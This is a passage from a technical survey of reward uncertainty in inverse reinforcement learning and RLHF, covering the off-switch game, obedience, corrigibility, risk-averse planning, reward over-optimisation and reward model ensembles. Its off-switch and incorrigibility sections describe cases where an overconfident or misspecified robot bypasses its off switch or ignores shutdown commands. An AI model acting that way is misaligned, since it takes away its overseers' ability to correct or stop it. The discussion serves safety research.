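The right-hand side is the return π would have if the mean reward were the true reward. So the policy that is best for the mean reward has the highest expected return. It also has the lowest expected regret, because regret is the best available return minus J(π), and the learner's choice doesn't affect the best available return.

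Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for many ways of combining the losses from different starting states, including taking the largest, but linearity proves it only when the losses are added or averaged. The theorem can fail for the largest loss. Suppose two rewards are equally likely. Under the first, coffee is better than tea by 0.9 at breakfast and by 1 at dinner. Under the second, tea is better by 1 at breakfast and by 0.9 at dinner. Under the mean reward, it is best to serve tea at breakfast and coffee at dinner, and the larger of the two losses is then 0.9 whichever reward is correct. Serving tea at both meals has a larger total loss on average, but its larger loss is 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, for an average of 0.5.

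The proof also requires the weights to be fixed in advance. A learner that expects to learn more about the reward can plan to adjust its behaviour to what it learns. Its weights then vary with the reward, and the mean alone no longer determines the expected return.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the learner believes that option A's reward exceeds option B's by D, where D is normally distributed with mean d > 0 and standard deviation s. Without asking, it chooses A. If it can ask and learn D first, it switches to B only when D is negative, and gains −D by doing so. The expected gain from asking is therefore E[max(−D, 0)].

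To calculate this, write D as d + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. D is negative when Z is below −d/s. Over that range, the −d part of the saving averages to −d times the probability of being there. The −sZ part averages to s times the normal density at d/s, because the derivative of the density φ(z) is −zφ(z). So

value of asking = s φ(d/s) − d Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(−d/s) is the probability that D is negative. With d = 0.5 and a correct spread of 1, the answer is worth 0.352 − 0.154 = 0.198. The table shows what learners with the same mean but different spreads do when the question costs 0.05 or 0.5.

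| Spread the learner believes | Value it calculates | If asking costs 0.05 | If asking costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | Does not ask, forgoes 0.148 | Does not ask, loses nothing |
| 1 (correct) | 0.198 | Asks | Does not ask |
| 4 | 1.36 | Asks, loses nothing | Asks, loses 0.302 |

An overconfident learner skips worthwhile questions that take little effort to ask, and an underconfident one gives up more for answers than they are worth. The loss cannot exceed the gap between the calculated and the true value of asking. Here that means the overconfident learner can lose at most 0.196 and the underconfident one at most 1.16. If the true spread were 4, the learner with a spread of 0.25 could lose almost 1.36.

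The spread in this formula is the standard deviation of the difference between the two options' values, so it depends on how those values are correlated. Its square is the variance of A's value plus the variance of B's value minus twice their covariance. Bajgar and colleagues calculate the value of asking from a formula Charles Clark published in 1961 for the mean of the larger of two correlated normal variables. The learner in the earlier example knows that tea beats coffee by 2 but is unsure how much the person values either. The answer to "which is better?" has no value to this learner because it already knows the answer. If it wrongly treats the two values as independent, each with a standard deviation of 3, it calculates a spread of 4.24 for the difference and will give up as much as 0.88 in value to ask.

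### Deferring to someone who can press the off switch

A person who can overrule a robot gives it a similar opportunity to learn. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with one robot and one person. The robot has thought of an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a reward of U, or switch itself off for a reward of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

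Let p(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the gain from waiting, Δ, is given by the formula for the value of asking, with the absolute value of the mean in place of d. A robot that expects U to be 0.5 gains 0.198 from waiting if its standard deviation is 1, but only 0.002 if it is 0.25. Both robots wait because waiting carries no penalty in this game, but the second has very little incentive to do so.

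People make mistakes, and a robot that allows for them may prefer to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the person is Boltzmann-rational, so that p(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Δ = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here p′ is the slope of p, which measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The formula follows from an identity for normal variables, E[U f(U)] = μ E[f(U)] + σ² E[f′(U)], with f = p. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random. The other term is the benefit of the person's decisions depending on U. If they do not depend on U, the slope is zero and waiting never helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that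 is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

A robot can estimate an action's mean value correctly and still choose badly because it is too certain of that value. Suppose an action is worth 2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, for a mean of 0.8, and the person has a β of 1. The person then makes the right decision 88% of the time, and waiting for that decision is worth 1.16. A robot that is certain the action is worth exactly 0.8 calculates that the person would mistakenly block it 31% of the time, so that waiting is worth only 0.55. It therefore acts at once and gets 0.8 on average, 0.36 less than it would have got by waiting.

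The reverse mistake is also harmful. If the action is worth exactly 0.8, but the robot thinks it is worth 2 or −2 with the probabilities above, the robot waits. It then gets 0.55 on average instead of 0.8, because the person sometimes blocks a good action.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a designer who could make a robot more willing to wait by exaggerating its uncertainty. In their simulation, customers differ in how much they value the action, and each gives the robot a noisy estimate of its value. The robot's average reward was highest when the spread of its belief matched that of the correct posterior. A wider spread gave the robot more incentive to wait but lowered its reward, more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

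The normal belief and the Boltzmann-rational person are convenient but unrealistic assumptions, and later work relaxes them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first sends a message about their preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate the value of acting. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. That analysis assumes both sides know the prior, and leaves open how the results depend on it.

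The original game has one decision and one source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn about U from another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

### Orders from a person who makes mistakes

An off switch allows only one kind of correction. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of known features. The person knows the weights, and the robot infers them from the orders so far. In most of the analysis, the robot's actions affect neither the next situation nor what it learns, so its best policy is to choose the action with the highest reward under the posterior mean of the weights.

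With a correct model, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It obeys every order only if the person is rational. As orders accumulate, it comes to follow only the optimal ones, so its long-run advantage over the obedient robot is largest with people who make many mistakes. But it learns more slowly from such people, because their orders are less informative.

The robot's confidence matters here because it determines how far an order moves the robot's estimate. If the robot overestimates β, one mistaken order can overturn a correct prior, as one cup of coffee did for the learner that assumed β = 5.

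A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate ignores its prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot will follow the first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of the weights would. A robot that uses the posterior mean might not, because some priors lead it to reject even a reasonable first order. The maximum likelihood robot also takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimate. However, it can't use a good prior to help it recognize a mistaken order.

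Neither kind of robot copes well with a missing feature. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, and its model contains only one feature, speed, with a positive or negative weight. No weight makes 50 the single best choice. If the owner orders 50, the car drives at 70 if its estimated weight is even slightly positive, and at 30 if it is slightly negative. Milli and colleagues find that a robot with missing features obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys, while a robot with extra, irrelevant features obeys too much but still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

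They also propose a test for missing features. A maximum likelihood robot should nearly always follow a person's first order. If it doesn't, its model is probably missing a feature, and it should be more obedient.

### When a shutdown tells the robot nothing

An off switch is most useful when the robot's model is wrong, but that is also when the robot may misread the person who presses it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises this objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows. Such a robot has a reason to follow a shutdown command if the command gives it information about which actions are valuable. Using a model like that of Milli and colleagues, Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes that reason.

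For example, suppose a robot thinks an action is worth either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and that the person has a β of 1. The action is actually worth −10, because it causes damage that the robot's reward function does not include. When the person presses the switch, the robot calculates that they would do this by mistake 27% of the time if the action were worth 1 and 5% of the time if it were worth 3. It becomes 85% sure that the action is worth 1, which is still better than shutting down. Further presses cannot bring its estimate below 1.

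If this robot can choose in advance, it bypasses the switch, because it values acting at 2 and waiting at 1.79. The robot is uncertain only about how good the action is. Adding a possible value of 5 would widen its prior without making it more willing to shut down, but adding a hypothesis under which the action is harmful would help.

Carey argues that a robot should follow shutdown commands even if parts of its prior or reward function are wrong, relying on a weaker assumption, for instance that one small, verified module works correctly. Carey also discusses difficulties with simple ways of achieving this.

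The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether treating shutdown as evidence is a strength or a flaw in such agents, citing Milli and colleagues for the first view and Carey for the second. Their formal results are compatible. Milli and colleagues show that selective disobedience gives better results on average if the model is right, but they also warn, as Carey does, that it can be disastrous if the model is wrong. They conclude that robots should lean towards obedience for now. Carey's argument is stronger for shutdown commands, because the benefit of ignoring a mistaken command is usually far smaller than the harm that ignoring a justified one can do.

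*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats uncertainty about the reward as something to balance, since too much of it also makes a system perform poorly. It suggests experiments on other ways to make systems corrigible, meaning that they cooperate when their creators try to correct them or shut them down.

One such proposal is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which considers environments where an agent can switch itself off but can also tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proves that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five of a standard set of corrigibility criteria across these environments. The proposed agent instead has several rewards in strict order of priority and considers its task only after the safety rewards are satisfied.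 Its deference therefore does not depend on the estimated task reward, but the safety rewards must be correct.

### Planning for bad outcomes

A learner that gives bad outcomes extra weight uses the spread of its posterior in every decision, even if it cannot ask anyone anything. The worst-case planner in inverse reward design is an extreme example. A common milder rule uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 10% level, this is a policy's average return over the worst 10% of the rewards in the posterior. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), Daniel Brown and colleagues mix it with the ordinary average:

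objective = λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

At λ = 1, the learner ignores the spread, and lower values make it more cautious.

If an option's return is normally distributed, its CVaR at the 10% level is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the learner can take a sure 4 or an option with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. It scores the uncertain option at 5 − 0.5 × 1.755 × 3 = 2.37 and takes the sure 4. If it underestimates the standard deviation as 1, it scores the option at 4.12 and takes it. This mistake lowers the cautious objective by 1.63 but raises expected reward by 1, so whether overconfidence does harm here depends on whether the caution was justified.

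Bajgar and colleagues compared cautious and ordinary policies as part of their work on a variational method, which approximates the posterior by fitting a normal distribution over Q-values. They used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. They used a slow sampling method to compute a nearly exact posterior for reference, and also tested AVRIL, an earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar. A correct 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. The intervals contained it in 89% of states with sampling, 90% with the new method, and only 52% with AVRIL.

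In the next table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns show how every policy performs under the reference posterior, so the average can exceed 100.

| Method | What the policy maximises | True return | Average over posterior | Average over worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Expected return | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Sampling | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
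| New variational method | Expected return | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| New variational method | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Expected return | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| None (true reward known) | True return | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With a good posterior, caution raised the worst-case average only slightly, by about 2 points for the sampling method and by less than 1 for the new variational method. It also lowered the variational method's average return by 17 points. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that their variational method captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean.

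AVRIL's ordinary policy did worse than random. That policy maximises expected return, so it depends only on the posterior's mean, not its narrow spread. The mean must therefore be wrong as well, and Bajgar and colleagues report that it is biased towards the prior. The cautious policy did much better, though still far worse than the other methods, so caution can help even when the posterior is poor.

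The last row shows that a cautious learner would reject the truly best policy. This policy looks bad under the posterior because it enters squares whose rewards the demonstrations left uncertain.

AVRIL's spread also depends heavily on a setting that ties its reward estimates to its Q-values. On a grid of nine squares, setting it to 0.2 gave standard deviations below 0.2 in five squares where the correct figures were between 40 and 64. Raising it to 0.5 reduced the spread to almost nothing in eight squares, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. A planner that relies on this spread can take too much or too little risk for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

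### Predicting people nearby

A robot that moves among people uses inferred rewards to predict where they will go. If it is too sure of its prediction, it may pass too close to someone.

Suppose a person is walking towards a door, and going straight is worth 1 more to them than swerving into the robot's path. A robot that assumes β = 5 predicts a 0.7% chance that they will swerve. The robot gains 1 by passing close and loses 100 in a collision, so it passes close whenever the predicted chance is below 1%, as it is here. But the person may swerve far more often if there is a spill on the floor that the robot cannot see. If they swerve 27% of the time, the rate implied by β = 1, passing close loses the robot 26 on average.

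The robot can guard against this by treating β as unknown. If it starts with a 99% probability that β is 5 and a 1% probability that β is 1, it estimates a 0.9% chance of a swerve and still passes close. After seeing the person swerve once, it raises that estimate to 8% and keeps its distance. Jaime Fisac and colleagues proposed this approach in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). It applies the idea behind Bobu and colleagues' test for missing hypotheses to movement.

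A robot needs to be more careful about some predictions than others. It can be far wrong about the path of someone walking away behind it without causing harm, but a small error about someone in front of it can cause a collision. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024), Kensuke Nakamura, Ran Tian and Andrea Bajcsy therefore measure a prediction failure by the regret it causes the robot rather than by the distance between the predicted and actual paths.

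### Choosing what to learn next

A learner that can request demonstrations has to decide which uncertainty to reduce. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) compare two aims the learner could have when it picks the starting state for the next demonstration. One is to learn as much as possible about the reward, and the other is to learn where its current policy would lose reward.

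In one of their examples, the aims conflict. In state 1, action A is worth 5 or 7 and action B is worth 1, so A is certainly better. In state 2, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better. Under an older rule, the agent asks about the state where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain. With β = 2, state 1 scores 1.0 and state 2 scores 0.86, so the agent asks about state 1, where no answer could change the policy.

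Another older rule can also waste a question by having the agent ask about the starting state from which its policy might lose most. Suppose the agent first makes a choice worth 2 or −2, then one worth 10 or −10, without knowing which action is better in either. The possible loss is larger from the first state because it includes both choices, so the agent asks about that state. At γ = 0.9, with either state equally likely to be the start, the expected regret is 10.5. Resolving the first choice reduces it to 9.5, while resolving the second reduces it to 1.

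The regret-directed method, PAC-EIG, sorts every alternative to the policy's current action into one of three classes: no better, slightly better or significantly better. It then requests the demonstration that should reveal most about these classes. The aim is a policy whose regret is below a limit ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Because the classes don't record how large a significant loss is, PAC-EIG with a small ε gives equal priority to the two choices in the last example, although one matters five times as much.

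Bajgar and colleagues prove that this method reaches its aim after a limited number of demonstrations on average. With |S| states and |A| actions, the limit is

4 log(3) × |A|³ × (|A| − 1)⁴ × |S|² / (δ × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, this comes to about nine trillion, so it is useful mainly for showing that learning will not stall forever. The probability in the guarantee also comes from the learner's own posterior, so an overconfident learner can satisfy the condition and stop asking while its policy is still poor.

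In experiments, the regret-directed approach helped most when much of the environment was irrelevant. On a grid of 100 squares with only two possible starting points, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero regret within 50 queries. Unweighted PAC-EIG and the method that sought information about the reward both did worse, so most of the gain came from ignoring states that the policy rarely visits. On a grid of 64 squares where the agent could start anywhere, learning about the reward and about regret gave similar results. Each experiment covered 16 random cases.

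A third older rule, which selects states where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict and requests demonstrations there, failed completely in one environment. The environment included a jail that the agent could not leave. Every action there had the same result, so the demonstrator acted at random. The rule selected the jail every time, and the learner gained no useful information. Both new methods found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 cases. The older rule does not distinguish randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's own ignorance, and demonstrations can reduce only the ignorance.

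An agent also needs a sound posterior to choose good questions. When Bajgar and colleagues let their variational method request up to 30 short demonstrations on random grids, it learned almost as well as the sampling method, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. Bajgar and colleagues attribute AVRIL's plateau to uncertainty estimates that did not update enough to guide further questions, although its biased mean may also have contributed. In Lunar Lander, where sampling was too slow for comparison, their variational method learned much more from demonstrations it chose than from random ones.

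Bajgar and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong β. They trained their method with every combination of four assumed values and the same four true values, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the demonstrator's best action. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than they were. With more data, the correct value mattered more, but a slight underestimate still did less harm than an overestimate. The test measured predictions of the demonstrator's actions rather than regret, so it does not show how much reward an agent would lose by assuming the wrong β.

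## Reward errors when a language model is trained on the estimate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, also infers a reward from behaviour and then acts on it, but the behaviour is choices rather than demonstrations. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. Its training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1.

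The person only has to recognise a good answer, not write one. Further training then adjusts the language model (the policy here) so that its answers score higher. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the initial model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), is the classic evidence that training a language model on an estimated reward can go wrong. In the paper, a stronger "gold" reward model replaced human judgement. As training moved the policy further from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

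In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared nine training methods on a small language model and found that all of them could still make the model worse once it drifted too far. With GRPO, a common method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the gold score peaked at 1.27 above its starting value. By then the proxy score had risen by 2.80.

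The regret bound applies to a learner that has finished optimising for its estimate of the reward. Developers usually stop training a language model well before that, so the harm from an error also depends on how the error affects the way training proceeds.

### Why likely outputs gain probability first

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which outputs gain probability during training. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number θ for each possible output y, and

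π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ exp(θ_z), where the sum runs over all outputs z

The average reward is V = Σ π(z) r(z). Raising θ_y increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(z) at the rate π(z)π(y). Adding up the effects on V gives

rate at which V changes with θ_y = π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, change each θ in proportion to this quantity. r(y) − V is the output's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the current average. The change is therefore proportional to the output's current probability times its advantage, so an excellent but unlikely output gets only a small update, even if the reward estimate is exact.

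Shang and colleagues illustrate this with five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. In one version, the best output starts with a probability of 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.5. The table shows the first update to each θ under the true reward and under a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Push under the proxy |
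|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the push on the mediocre output is eight times as large as the push on the best one. Since probabilities must sum to 1, the best output at first becomes less likely. If the policy reaches the point of assigning 97% probability to the mediocre output and 3% to the best one, V is 0.806 and the push on the best output is 0.03 × 0.194 = 0.006, so training almost stalls. Under the proxy, only the best output gets a positive push, so the policy moves straight towards it.

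Let p be the best output's starting probability. Shang and colleagues prove that reaching a nearly optimal average takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) under the true reward, and at most order 1/p under the proxy. The ratio between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but making p ten trillion times smaller increases it only tenfold.

The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients, very small training steps and outputs that share no features. Its conditions are also much stricter than those in the example. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad outputs with a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The simulations show the same stall at starting probabilities of 5% to 15%, including when the algorithm estimates gradients from samples.

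Outputs of a real language model share features, so training that changes the probability of one output also changes the probability of others. If a mediocre output resembles the best one, learning to produce it can help the policy learn the best one, so underrating the mediocre output may do harm. If their features point in opposite directions, the mediocre output can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

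### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

These dynamics lead Shang and colleagues to sort reward errors by their effect on training.

| Effect | Error in the proxy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad output scores above the best one | The policy learns the bad output |
| Harmful | A bad output that starts out likelier than the best one scores above the starting average but below the best | The policy can stall on the bad output |
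| Benign | An output other than the best has a wrong score below the starting average | The output generally loses probability anyway |
| Benign | An output that is very unlikely at the start has a wrong score | The output has almost no effect on training |
| Beneficial | A mediocre output that starts out likelier than the best one gets a low score | The policy avoids stalling on it |

The first case is benign because the average proxy reward never falls during this idealised training, so an output that starts below the average stays below it. In the example, the starting average is 0, so scoring a bad output at −0.3 instead of −1 would matter little.

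The other benign case holds only for a limited training time. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers an overrated output only if its starting probability is below a limit, and that limit falls exponentially with the length of training. When feature vectors have length 1, each extra unit of time divides the limit by about 22,000. An overrated output that is harmless in a short run can therefore become dominant in a long one, much as the policies trained on the Mirage reward found the one place it overrated.

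In the beneficial case, an inaccurate reward speeds up learning. The proxy in the example has a STARC distance of 0.41 from the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, because it scores the mediocre output far too low. A learner that fully optimised this proxy would still choose the best output, with no regret, and would learn to do so sooner than with the true reward. But if the best output were unavailable, the proxy would give the learner no reason to prefer the mediocre output to a bad one.

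### Testing reward models before training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer highest. This measure treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware version of the measure ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the average score of the language model's answers before training, since training is unlikely to favour them. For example, if that average is 0, scoring the preferred answer at −0.5 and the rejected one at −0.3 does not count as a mistake.

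The experiments tested both measures with four language models of one to three billion parameters and 13 reward models. Each language model was trained on each reward model three times, with another reward model as the true reward. The harm-aware measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would raise the true reward most. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually sacrificed less of the available improvement than choosing the one with the highest ordinary accuracy.

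The predictions were still poor. Every correlation with the improvement in true reward was below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely answers did not consistently help, although the theory implies that errors on unlikely answers matter less. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, predicted the results much worse than accuracy on the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the size of the true rewards, and that benchmarks may not cover the relevant answers.

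### Partial credit

The theory also applies to tasks that a program can check. Shang and colleagues asked a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model initially follows only the easy instruction 57% of the time, only the hard one 2%, and both 3%. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.325. The push towards each behaviour is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This is 0.57 × 0.175 = 0.100 for following only the easy instruction and 0.03 × 0.675 = 0.020 for following both. With the all-or-nothing reward, the push is −0.017 for following only the easy instruction and 0.029 for following both.

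When one instruction was noticeably easier than the other, partial credit could leave the model following only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at first, either reward tended to work.

The all-or-nothing reward was less dependable than this suggests. In the main setting, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. A model that never follows both instructions always gets a reward of 0, so it has nothing to learn from. Each training step used 1,536 answers, so if the model followed both instructions once in 10,000 answers, about 86% of steps would contain no success. For some other pairs of instructions, the model learned both with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues chose which pairs to report as representative, so the experiments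 show that partial credit can do harm but not how often it does.

### Accurate rewards that separate answers too little

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still be a poor basis for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, which means that the answers the language model is likely to give all score nearly the same. Every advantage is then close to zero, so training hardly changes the model.

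They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times longer. Scaling up all scores by a constant raises the variance, but this does not help if the reward model gives widely different scores to unlikely answers and similar scores to likely ones.

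Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, putting all rewards on the same scale. They trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the language model's own answers and comparisons between answers from an existing dataset. They also compressed the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated the answers less. The table shows four of the seven reward functions.

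| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the improvement, partly because the comparison included a perfectly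 accurate reward built to have low variance.

High variance does not make up for inaccuracy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most but did not produce the best language model. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall. Which reward model was best also depended on the language model, because language models give different answers and so produce different variances.

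In Shang and colleagues' example, training on the true reward stalls on a mediocre output because the reward's variance falls to about 0.001 when 97% of the probability is on that output. The initial variance does not explain the stall, since it is 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 under the proxy, which trains the model faster.

None of this affects a system that uses the reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers. Its choice depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, even if it gives the answers nearly equal scores.

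### Ensembles that agree on a mistake

A single score doesn't show how uncertain it is. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Thomas Coste and colleagues tried this for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024). They compared using the average score, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between models. The last two penalise disagreement, and both reduced over-optimisation.

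Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) made this point and concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but do not eliminate it. If every model overrates long answers, for instance, they may all give a long and useless answer the same high score, and the penalty for disagreement is then zero.

Suppose five reward models each make errors with a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The expected variance between their scores is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. But their average has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2 / 5 = 0.84, because averaging cannot remove the shared part of the errors. The small spread between scores therefore makes the ensemble look much more certain than it should, and even a hundred models would leave an error variance of 0.80. This is the earlier problem of wrong correlations,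 but between estimators rather than options.

### Pessimistic rewards and calibration

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ways of combining an ensemble from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make an answer's reward distribution worse, at a price of c for each unit of KL divergence from the original. The resulting pessimistic reward is

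−c × log E[exp(−r / c)]

If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r / c)] = exp(−μ / c + σ² / 2c²). The pessimistic reward is therefore

μ − σ² / 2c

When c is very large, only the average score remains. As c approaches zero, the general formula gives the lowest score in the ensemble. When scores are normally distributed, the formula matches the variance penalty and sets its multiplier, which developers would otherwise have to tune, to 1 / 2c. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting c to the strength of the penalty for drifting from the initial model, although they acknowledge the two need not be equal.

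The normal formula can mislead if the reward models' scores form separate groups. Suppose eight models score an answer at 4 and two score it at −2. With c = 0.5, the general formula gives −1.2, while the normal one gives −3.6, which is lower than any model's score.

More importantly, the variance must be calibrated, meaning that it must match how wrong the reward model is. In the example with correlated errors, c = 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.2 when the correct penalty is 0.84. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. The usual way of recording preferences also loses information, because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

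Hahami and colleagues report no experiments. They show that treating training as Bayesian inference, with no adversary, leads to the same formula with the sign reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward. So the decision to be pessimistic is separate from the decision about how to measure uncertainty.

### Better calibration and better answers

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better choices. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. The score can be wrong because the reward model estimates this probability badly, or because the probability depends on which model finishes the solution. If a strong model succeeds from some step 80% of the time and a weaker one 50%, a reward model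 that is exactly right about the strong model overrates the step by 30 percentage points for the weaker one.

Their method, BayesianPRM, deals with the two errors in turn. A small network, trained on held-out solutions, first gives more weight to the ensemble members likely to be reliable for the step being scored. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(−r / b) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here r is the member's score and b sets the strength of the correction. If two members have equal weights and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, setting b = 0.5 lowers the combined score from 0.70 to 0.62.

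The table compares BayesianPRM with a standard process reward model and two recent alternatives, BetaPRM and DreamPRM, on four sets of problems that combine images and text. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions. The last column shows results when the reward model picks one of 16 answers.

| Reward model | Calibration error | Brier score | Correct answers |
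|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.257 | 0.209 | 54.96% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 55.65% |
| DreamPRM | 0.286 | 0.230 | 55.58% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 56.50% |

BayesianPRM reduced calibration error by 28% but raised the share of correct answers by only about 1.5 percentage points. BetaPRM and DreamPRM chose better answers than the standard model despite being worse calibrated. Both results fit the earlier finding that some errors, such as shifting every score by the same amount, do not change a decision.

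Both corrections contributed a little. Removing the reliability weights lowered the average by 0.6 percentage points, and removing the shift towards lower scores lowered it by 0.8. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs on a single set of problems. The test also used the reward model only to select answers, so it does not show whether the method would still work if a policy were trained against the reward model.

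### Planning for the worst regret

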